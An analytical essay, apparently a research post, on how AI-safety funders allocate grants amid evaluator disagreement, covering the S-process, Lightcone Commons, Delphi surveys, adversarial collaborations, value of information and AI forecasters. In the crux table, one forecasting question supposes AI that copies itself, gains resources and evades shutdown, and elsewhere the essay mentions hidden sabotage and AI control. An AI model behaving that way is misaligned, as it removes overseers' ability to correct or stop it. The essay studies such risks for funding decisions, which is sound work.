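Ana and Cho both gave Theory a 1, but it gets $1 million because Ben puts it first and nobody else has to agree. The S-process therefore works much like a champion rule, except that each champion can spend only as much as the funder lets them direct. If the funder instead spent the $3 million according to the average score, lowering a recipient's average by 4 after each half-million it received, Evaluations and Interpretability would get $1 million each, and Theory and Oversight only $0.5 million each.

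The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) acknowledges that the S-process generally favors projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", so the list of grants doesn't represent the group's average opinion.

The fund gives averaging a small role. In 2025 it created a simulated evaluator, the "Synthetic Mean Recommender", whose curves were the equally weighted average of everyone's. It directed $3.58 million, about 10% of the total. Its largest recommendation was $676,000 for the research nonprofit FAR AI, which got only $243,000 from the three tracks combined. Its next largest was $431,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, which got $325,000 from the tracks. These two organizations may be real counterparts of Evaluations, which many people consider good but nobody puts first.

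The terms of those two grants may also have helped. Both organizations asked for much of the money as a matching pledge, under which the fund pays 25 cents for each dollar they raise elsewhere. FAR AI had to raise almost $2.9 million to collect its full pledge of $719,000. The software gives such requests a higher value because they bring in outside money. This makes sense only if the other donors wouldn't otherwise have given to equally good projects.

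The fund publishes amounts by track rather than by evaluator, so outsiders can't count how many grants depended on one person. In 2025, 33 of the 88 listed recommendations drew on only one of the three tracks, and 9 drew on all three. PIBBSS, a research organization that studies intelligent behavior in biological and social systems, got $1 million from the freedom track and $12,000 from the main track. Once some evaluators have funded most of what a project needs, the others have good reason to spend their money elsewhere, even if they like the project just as much, so the smaller amount doesn't mean that the main track's evaluators thought little of PIBBSS.

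An evaluator who considers a grant a mistake can publicly disendorse it but can't block it. In 2025, at least two evaluators disendorsed a $667,000 grant to Ovelle Bio, and at least one disendorsed a $30,000 grant to Zig Zag Technology. Disendorsing a grant warns other donors, but it offers little protection against harmful research if the grant is still paid.

### Hiding a shared favorite

Whoever pays for Evaluations has less money left for their own favorite, so each evaluator has a reason to pretend to like it less. Suppose Ana reports a 3 for Evaluations instead of her honest 6. On her second turn she then funds Interpretability again, and Ben or Cho pays for Evaluations. If we add up her honest scores for every half-million that the four projects receive, counting negative scores as zero, Ana's total rises from 18 to 23.

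If all three report a 3, nobody funds Evaluations. Ana then gets 17 points, Ben 21 and Cho 16, compared with 18, 27 and 22 when everyone is honest. Quadratic funding addresses this free-rider problem with a subsidy, whereas the S-process relies mostly on evaluators' honesty and the funder's ability to notice dishonesty.

That may be enough among people who know one another. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been an evaluator for the fund four times since 2021, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. He credits the fund with shutting out people who try to game it. The funder also sets evaluators' budgets at the end, so someone who praised Evaluations in every meeting and then gave it a 3 might have less to spend. But a 4 would have worked just as well for Ana, and a funder could hardly tell a dishonest 4 from a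 sincere one.

### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

The same problem arises between funders. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* points out that investors want to fund a good company first because they get a larger share for their money, but donors want to fund a good project last. If others pay for the projects that everyone likes, a donor has more left for the ones only they care about.

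Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to let many funders use a version of the S-process together. Oliver Habryka, who leads the project, had helped develop the earlier software. Funders can rank projects themselves, defer to one or more evaluators, or do both, and they can bring their own evaluators. They can see the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing any money.

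When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets for the round. Suppose a funder with $2 million wants a project to have $150,000, and a funder with $1 million wants it to have $100,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, paying about $66,700 and $33,300. The larger funder then pays the remaining $50,000, bringing its total to about $116,700.

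If Ana, Ben and Cho were funders with $1 million each, they would each pay about $167,000 toward the first half-million for Evaluations. That would leave each of them about $833,000 for their own favorite, whoever moved first. (Ben values Evaluations exactly as much as a second half-million for Theory, so this assumes he is willing to share.)

Proportional splitting is fairer than leaving the cost to whoever reaches the project first, but funders can still gain by hiding their preferences. If the smaller funder in the earlier example pretends not to care about the project, the larger one pays the whole $150,000. The project gets the same amount, and the smaller funder saves $33,300. The larger funder could instead bring only $1 million to the platform and spend the other million elsewhere. The two would then split the first $100,000 equally, saving the larger funder about $16,700. Lightcone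 Commons calls its rule "good enough" rather than perfect, which seems reasonable as long as the funders expect to work together again.

Any change in one funder's plans affects what the others pay. If the smaller funder withdraws, the larger one has to decide whether the project is still worth $150,000 of their own money. The round therefore ends only when every funder has approved their final list. Funders then have two months to pay, and the platform bars anyone who doesn't.

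Funders and evaluators can't veto one another's choices. The launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, promises "no vetoes or constraints" on recommendations. If Cho thinks a theory project would speed up dangerous capabilities, Cho can argue against it and refuse to contribute, but can't stop Ben from backing it. This lets people with opposing worldviews share a platform, since none of them has to defend the others' grants. But the platform offers little protection against the unilateralist's curse. It can refuse to process a grant through its own nonprofit or company, but the funder can still pay the recipient directly.

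Funders pay a fee of 5% on top of their grants, of which 3% goes to the platform and 2% to the evaluators they followed. Larger funders pay lower fees. At the 2% rate, an evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This gives capable people a reason to do the work, but it also means that an evaluator loses income by telling a funder that nothing more is worth funding this quarter.

The platform plans a round every three months. For projects that can't wait, a funder can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants, as in regranting. If someone uses that budget to give a project $10,000 and the next round also supports it, the first $10,000 of the round's grant to that project refills the budget. This encourages people to act early on projects they expect others to like, but gives them less reason to back an idea that only they understand.

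Lightcone Commons expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Its early list of funders included Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and the ARM Fund, and the two funds planned to contribute about $2 million each. Applications closed in late August, and the grants have since been decided.

### Complaints from inside the 2026 round

The S-process can be only as good as the curves that evaluators draw. *SFF is very suboptimal* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) describes the experience of one of the six main-track evaluators in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Stein-Perlman liked the basic idea because evaluators with different perspectives can each fund the projects they think are best, while the funder gives up little power. But Stein-Perlman called the fund's version "bad": slow, full of software bugs, and unpleasant for both evaluators and applicants.

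One problem was that evaluators had too little time. The fund told them to expect 30 hours of work, but Stein-Perlman found that the required tasks alone took much longer. For one task, evaluators had an hour to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications, or 18 to 24 seconds each. The applications were so long that Stein-Perlman probably didn't read any in full. If the twelve evaluators of 2025 had kept to 30 hours each, they would have directed about $95,000 per hour of work.

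A more serious problem is that some curves didn't match what evaluators believed, and the software turns even an inaccurate curve into a precise grant recommendation. One experienced evaluator's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. After Stein-Perlman objected, the evaluator changed the curves for some applicants. The settings for matching pledges were worse, because the organizers explained the details only at the end, and Stein-Perlman suspects that several people left the defaults in place.

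Stein-Perlman also thinks evaluators paid too little attention to how soon applicants would run out of money and to which projects Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, would fund anyway. Both matter because they affect a project's marginal value.

The head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the process and builds its software, replied with several corrections. Evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, but needed to form opinions on only 50, and they had tools for dividing up the work. One bug that made the skimming task impossible to complete affected three proposals, and the developers fixed it within a day. The edit log showed that the software had reverted one of Stein-Perlman's notes to an earlier version and cut three others short, and the team offered to help restore them.

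The organizers also defended the long application, arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort proposals. They answered the complaint that applicants wait five months for a decision by saying that speculators had approved more than $8 million in early grants in April and May. These answers address some of the complaints about procedure, but not the claim that people misunderstood their own curves. Even 50 proposals in 30 hours allows only 36 minutes for each, and that leaves no time for meetings.

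Another evaluator from the same round endorsed the criticisms in a comment. Mowshowitz also considered the specific complaints valid but remained positive about the process overall. The core process had barely changed since Mowshowitz's first round in 2021, except that speculators now screen applications first. In 2021, too, evaluators set a project's first-dollar value and the most money it could use, and one evaluator could give money to a project that another disliked. By 2026 there was more money to give and the projects were much better, but evaluators couldn't keep more than 200 of them in mind at once. Mowshowitz had often spent well over 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times as much, and still felt short of time.

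Mowshowitz also pointed out that evaluators have to express many conflicting considerations as one marginal value for each dollar, a problem that better software may not solve. Their curves, like single scores, therefore don't show why they disagree. Those reasons have to come from the written notes and discussions, and evaluators who are short of time will probably write less.

Lightcone Commons tries to reduce evaluators' workload by letting them ignore applications outside their field. Mowshowitz planned to do this as an evaluator in its first round, a role that gave him a financial interest in the platform when he recommended it. Specialization should improve the curves that evaluators do draw, but a theory proposal may go unread if no evaluator in that round knows or cares about theory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund at least has every evaluator skim every application.

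Both organizations also use AI to save time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added AI to several parts of its process in 2026. One new tool suggests improvements to evaluators' notes, based on seven features of the most useful past notes. Evaluators often read AI summaries instead of full applications. Mowshowitz found the AI tools very helpful. Habryka plans to build new ones for Lightcone Commons that give evaluators more choice in how they use AI.

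Reading a summary is probably better than spending 20 seconds on the original application, but summaries may make the evaluators less independent. If a summary leaves out the one idea that makes a theory project promising, everyone who relies on it will miss that idea, including the person who might have championed the project. A funder could reduce this risk by having at least one evaluator read each application in full before seeing the summary or anyone else's notes.

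### Are the grants better than a panel's?

Nobody appears to have compared the S-process with an ordinary panel on the same proposals, so the evidence is indirect. Stein-Perlman, who took part in the process, made an informed guess that the fund's grants produce more than half of the value that a better system could get from the same budget. That estimate doesn't show whether the S-process does better than a panel that averages scores or takes a vote.

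Tallinn's continued use of the S-process is another favorable sign. Most rounds since late 2022 have distributed more than the fund estimated, and the 2025 total was well above the estimated range of $10 million to $20 million. Tallinn may have concluded from the evaluators' work that there were more good projects than expected. But a funder can be satisfied with a process because it responds to their views, whether or not the grants reduce the risk from AI.

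Research on champion rules suggests that letting one person overrule a panel can work about as well as following average scores, but it doesn't show that the S-process works better. The S-process also differs importantly from those rules because its evaluators revise their curves after discussion and take one another's spending into account.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund could run a better test with data it already has. It could take the final curves from a round a few years ago and simulate spending the whole budget through the average evaluator. Some projects would get much more money than they did, and others much less. Independent researchers who didn't know which rule had favored which project could then assess what each group achieved.

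The fund recommended $426,000 for Timaeus in 2023 and another $276,000 in 2025. Only $1,000 of the 2025 amount came from the average evaluator. The average evaluator had less reason to support Timaeus once others had paid, so this doesn't show that a panel would have turned it down. Rerunning the simulation with only the average evaluator would show how much Timaeus would have received.

The projects that the S-process chose would still have benefited from its money. In later rounds, the fund could avoid that problem by choosing at random among some of the projects the two rules disagree on.

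## Can the disagreement be narrowed before the money is divided?

The S-process includes discussion but still works if the evaluators never agree. A funder might prefer to reduce the disagreement first, which should be possible in theory. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if they started from the same assumptions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives two reasons this may not help much in practice. People seldom start from the same assumptions, and they can't easily be sure what the others honestly think.

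### Three rounds with 272 experts

In the Delphi method, experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* applied this method to 24 risks, with rounds in September, October and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each rated only the risks they knew about. In the second and third rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and could revise their own.

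The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if more than 60% of the experts chose the median answer and at least 90% were within one point of it on a five-point scale. The experts largely agreed on who is most vulnerable (users and the public) and who is mainly responsible for acting (developers of general-purpose AI, governments and other rule-makers). They agreed much less on ratings in the middle of the scale, reaching consensus on 14% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of "moderately vulnerable", compared with 81% of those with a median of "extremely vulnerable".

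Arithmetic explains part of that contrast. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, more than half of the experts must have answered 5, so the group is already close to the 60% it needs. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee a similar level of agreement.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, the highest being a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. On average, the experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. After three rounds, they still differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were, and more so for risks without a historical record. One of these is misalignment, the risk that matters most to an alignment funder.

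The researchers distinguish between empirical and normative disagreement. Who is exposed to a risk is mostly an empirical question, which better evidence could settle. More data won't settle who should be responsible, because that depends mostly on normative questions, such as how much blame belongs to a company that only supplied the computing power.

The experts in the study judged how bad each risk was, but not which research would reduce it, and available grants may do little about even a grave risk. They expected "pragmatic" precautions to lower the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by 8 percentage points, to 9%. But each expert imagined different precautions, so their estimates don't show how much interpretability or any other research direction would contribute. The researchers suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable different precautions are, which would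 be much more useful to a funder.

### Learning or conformity?

When experts converge, they may have learned from one another's reasons or merely moved toward the majority view. Anonymity removes the pressure to agree with famous colleagues, but experts can still see what the majority thinks from a chart of the group's ratings.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho see that their scores for Theory (1, 10 and 1) average 4, and each moves halfway to that average. Their new scores are 2.5, 7 and 2.5. The average is still 4, so the funder has learned nothing about Theory, although the panel looks much more united. A champion rule that requires a score of at least 8 would have funded Theory before the scores changed but not after.

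A funder could test for conformity by showing half of the evaluators only the group's scores and the other half only the written reasons. If the scores-only group converges as much as the other, the reasons probably aren't changing people's minds. The funder should also keep the first-round scores, which are the last fully independent ones. The Delphi researchers have published their data, so others could examine who changed their scores between rounds and in which direction. They would have to allow for the fact that some people may have kept their earlier answers only because the survey filled them in.

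### Eight weeks of argument

An adversarial collaboration asks people on opposite sides to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this after its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in that tournament barely changed the views of either specialists or superforecasters, even though they had incentives to share their best arguments. Some critics blamed a lack of serious engagement.

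*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which was smaller and more intense. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

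The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The skeptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and wanted to see real systems behave dangerously. They also expected slower change, with a median date of 2450 for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

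The size of the disagreement also depends on the question asked. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, to at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction and a collapse in wellbeing. One skeptic considered even a 1% risk high. Two evaluators can therefore disagree sharply about the chance of extinction by 2100 and still want to fund the same research.

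Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some of these last scholars had learned when each side's theory holds. Knowing that could help a funder choose between research directions, even if nobody changes their mind.

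### Which questions would change their minds?

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of them questions due to be answered by 2030. Everyone then made forecasts on the most promising ones. The table shows each group's median estimates of the chance that the answer will be yes, and of the risk of existential catastrophe if it is yes and if it is no.

| Question | Concerned: chance of yes | Skeptics: chance of yes | Concerned: risk if yes / no | Skeptics: risk if yes / no |
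|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown? | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Will three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates? | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Will chosen experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment? | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Will the US require testing before AI systems are released? | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
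| Will AI forecast better than a team of ten superforecasters? | 33% | 19% | 26% / 21% | 0.2% / 0.1% |
| Will AI solve one of several famous problems in mathematics? | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The groups disagreed greatly about whether the US would require testing, but this wasn't a crux, because the answer wouldn't have changed either group's median estimate of the risk. A theoretical solution to alignment would have reassured the concerned group almost completely without changing the skeptics' estimate. Among the questions that would be answered by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

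The question about AI evading shutdown was expected to narrow the gap between the groups the most, but only by about 5%. In one typical pair, the skeptic (Blake) put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant (Yael) put it at 22.9%. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% if the answer were yes and fall to 19.4% if it were no, while Blake's would barely move, so the gap would either widen to about 30 points or narrow to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes, which makes the expected gap about 21.7 points, only one point less than before.

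Even that small improvement depends on whose forecast is right. Yael put the chance of a yes at 31.5%, which leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points. The gap shrinks only if Blake, whose forecast was 15%, is closer to the truth. If two people agree on how likely a crux is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average. Ana and Ben should therefore look for questions whose answers they predict very differently but would interpret the same way.

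### What has happened to the cruxes since 2023

The evidence below suggests that the question about AI forecasters is close to a yes. The groups predicted that a yes would leave their median estimates at 26% and 0.2%, no closer than before, and that a yes to the mathematics question would leave them at 20% and 0.12%. The participants spent only about ten minutes on each of these forecasts, so they may react more strongly to real events than they predicted.

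The question about evading shutdown matters more, but its deadline is the end of 2030. Much of the expected agreement would come if the answer is no, because the concerned group would become less worried after several years without clear evidence of the danger.

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament have so far been about equally accurate, so their results don't yet show which group to trust. Both groups underestimated AI progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

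The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers whether AI will greatly speed up its own development, as many people concerned about AI expect. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first time panelists revised a forecast from an earlier survey. Repeating questions should show whether events narrow disagreements that argument doesn't.

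### An agreement without a ranking

Another way to narrow disagreement is to draft a text that everyone can accept. For the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an eight-person committee combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report and more than a dozen other frameworks into a draft. The committee sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore in April 2025, where more than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it. The committee revised the draft several times in response to their comments.

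The result organizes technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It lists topics as priorities but doesn't rank them or suggest how to divide a budget. That helps explain how its contributors could include both Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Buck Shlegeris. A theorist and an interpretability researcher can both endorse a list that contains their work, even if neither would fund the other's.

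A funder can still use the list to check whether its applicants have overlooked a whole area. The document also defines terms such as "alignment" and "control", without claiming that its definitions are the best. A panel that adopted them before scoring would avoid some disagreements that come only from using words differently. A funder looking for partners could start with the research that Song and colleagues say rival companies and countries would benefit from sharing, such as methods for verifying what a system does.

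### How much is a test worth?

If a crux is an empirical question, the funder can pay someone to investigate it. The value of information is the extra good the funder can expect to do by learning the answer before deciding. It depends on whether the answer would change the grants, and an answer can change people's beliefs without doing that.

Suppose a funder has $3 million, and each million spent on Evaluations does 4 units of good. Each million spent on Theory does 10 units if its central assumption is true and nothing if it is false. The funder gives the assumption a 30% chance of being true, so a million spent on Theory does 3 units of good on average. Without more information, the funder should spend all the money on Evaluations, for a total of 12 units.

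A perfect test would find the assumption true 30% of the time, and the funder would then switch to Theory. Each million left after paying for the test would produce an expected 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 units. If the test cost $300,000, the remaining $2.7 million would produce about 15.7 units, 3.7 more than the 12 expected without the test. The test would be worth buying at any price up to about $931,000, which would leave $2.07 million to produce the same 12 units.

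Real tests make mistakes. The table assumes that a test is equally accurate whether the assumption is true or false.

| Accuracy of the test | Chance the assumption is true after a good result | Does the funder switch to Theory? | Highest price worth paying |
|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 100% | 100% | Yes | $931,000 |
| 80% | 63% | Yes | $541,000 |
| 60% | 39% | No | $0 |

A good result on the least accurate test raises the chance from 30% to 39%, but the funder needs at least 40% before Theory beats Evaluations. The money would go to Evaluations whatever the result, so the test is worthless. Before paying for a test, a funder should therefore ask which grants each possible result would change. Ana and Ben should answer the same question in writing, because otherwise either could explain away an unwelcome result.

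Delay can also cancel the benefit of testing. With the 80% test at $300,000, the funder expects 13.2 units instead of 12. If waiting for the result made the remaining money a tenth less useful, the total would fall to 11.9, and the funder would do better to fund Evaluations immediately. This is a serious concern for anyone who shares Coefficient Giving's view that money is worth more now than in two years. But the same test is more attractive when the budget is larger. For a funder with $30 million and the same returns per million, it would be worth up to $5.4 million and cost no more to run.

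### Paying after the results are in

Retroactive funding avoids part of the disagreement by paying for work after people can see what it achieved. Researchers still need salaries in the meantime. With impact certificates, investors cover those salaries in exchange for shares in a project, which pay out if the project later wins a prize.

Suppose Theory costs $1 million and a funder promises $5 million if it succeeds. Ben gives it a 30% chance, so he expects an average payout of $1.5 million and would invest. Ana gives it a 2% chance, so she expects only $100,000 and wouldn't. People who believe in the project pay for it upfront, and the funder pays nothing if it fails.

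Manifund tested impact certificates in 2023 and rated its work on them 7 out of 10, judging that they worked as intended but weren't yet in strong demand. Only about $45,000 of the $2.06 million it sent to projects that year went through certificates. The first round divided $30,000 among 20 forecasting projects. Manifund considered it a success overall but thought the projects weren't quite as good as those in an earlier program of ordinary grants, possibly because there was so little money. It gave 2 out of 10 to an attempt to sell shares in essays entered in Open Philanthropy's $225,000 contest, which included only five essays, none of them winners.

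Finding someone to pay the prizes was the hardest part, because most donors want to fund future work rather than reward past work. Manifund had also hoped investors would seek out good projects and help them, but that rarely happened. Results came in slowly even for these small projects, and the value of alignment research can take much longer to become clear.

If Ana and Ben disagree about what counts as success, retroactive funding would also only postpone their dispute. If Ana awards the prize, investors have to predict her opinion of Theory, not whether it has reduced any risk. A prize for a specific result, such as a proof or a method that catches hidden sabotage in a planned test, avoids much of that problem.

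Investors also have too little reason to avoid dangerous research. If a project might produce a breakthrough or a serious accident, they share the prize for a breakthrough but lose at most their stake if there is an accident. The judges would need to reduce a project's prize to account for the risks it took, even if nothing went wrong.

### Could AI forecasters settle a crux?

A funder could ask an AI system to predict a result instead of waiting for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, uses an ensemble of models to search for evidence and combines their forecasts. It ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets,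 which often require judgment about unusual events.

The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on later questions. Good Judgment, a company that organizes professional superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that AI had caught up with a "frozen" baseline. The company has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

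Other comparisons were less favorable to AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters on the website Metaculus still led individual AI systems. It also cautions against trusting studies that test models on past events, because the models may have seen the answers. Metaculus results in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* suggested that the models of May 2026 were close to the site's crowd but still well behind its professionals. Stronger models have come out since.

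Many questions on forecasting benchmarks come with a market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, had reliably beaten the price they were given, and 442 did worse. A system can therefore score well by copying the market price with little change. Funders have no market price for whether a theory team's central assumption is true, so a good score on market questions is weak evidence that a system can judge that assumption.

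AI forecasts are still cheap enough to try on questions that will have clear answers within a year or two, such as whether a monitoring method will pass a planned test or whether a team will meet its first milestone. The funder could record the AI's predictions alongside Ana's and Ben's and compare all three with the results. For a test like the one in the earlier example, an AI forecast that was right 80% of the time would be as useful as the experiment and would cost almost nothing.

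The funder would first need evidence that the AI was that accurate on alignment questions. Ana and Ben would also have to accept its forecasts, and Ben may doubt that a system trained on what people already know will recognize a good idea that most experts reject. Running several models wouldn't necessarily resolve his doubt, since they share many of the same errors. AI developers, including xAI and Google DeepMind, also make some of the best forecasting systems, so a funder may not want to rely on those systems to forecast how dangerous AI will be.
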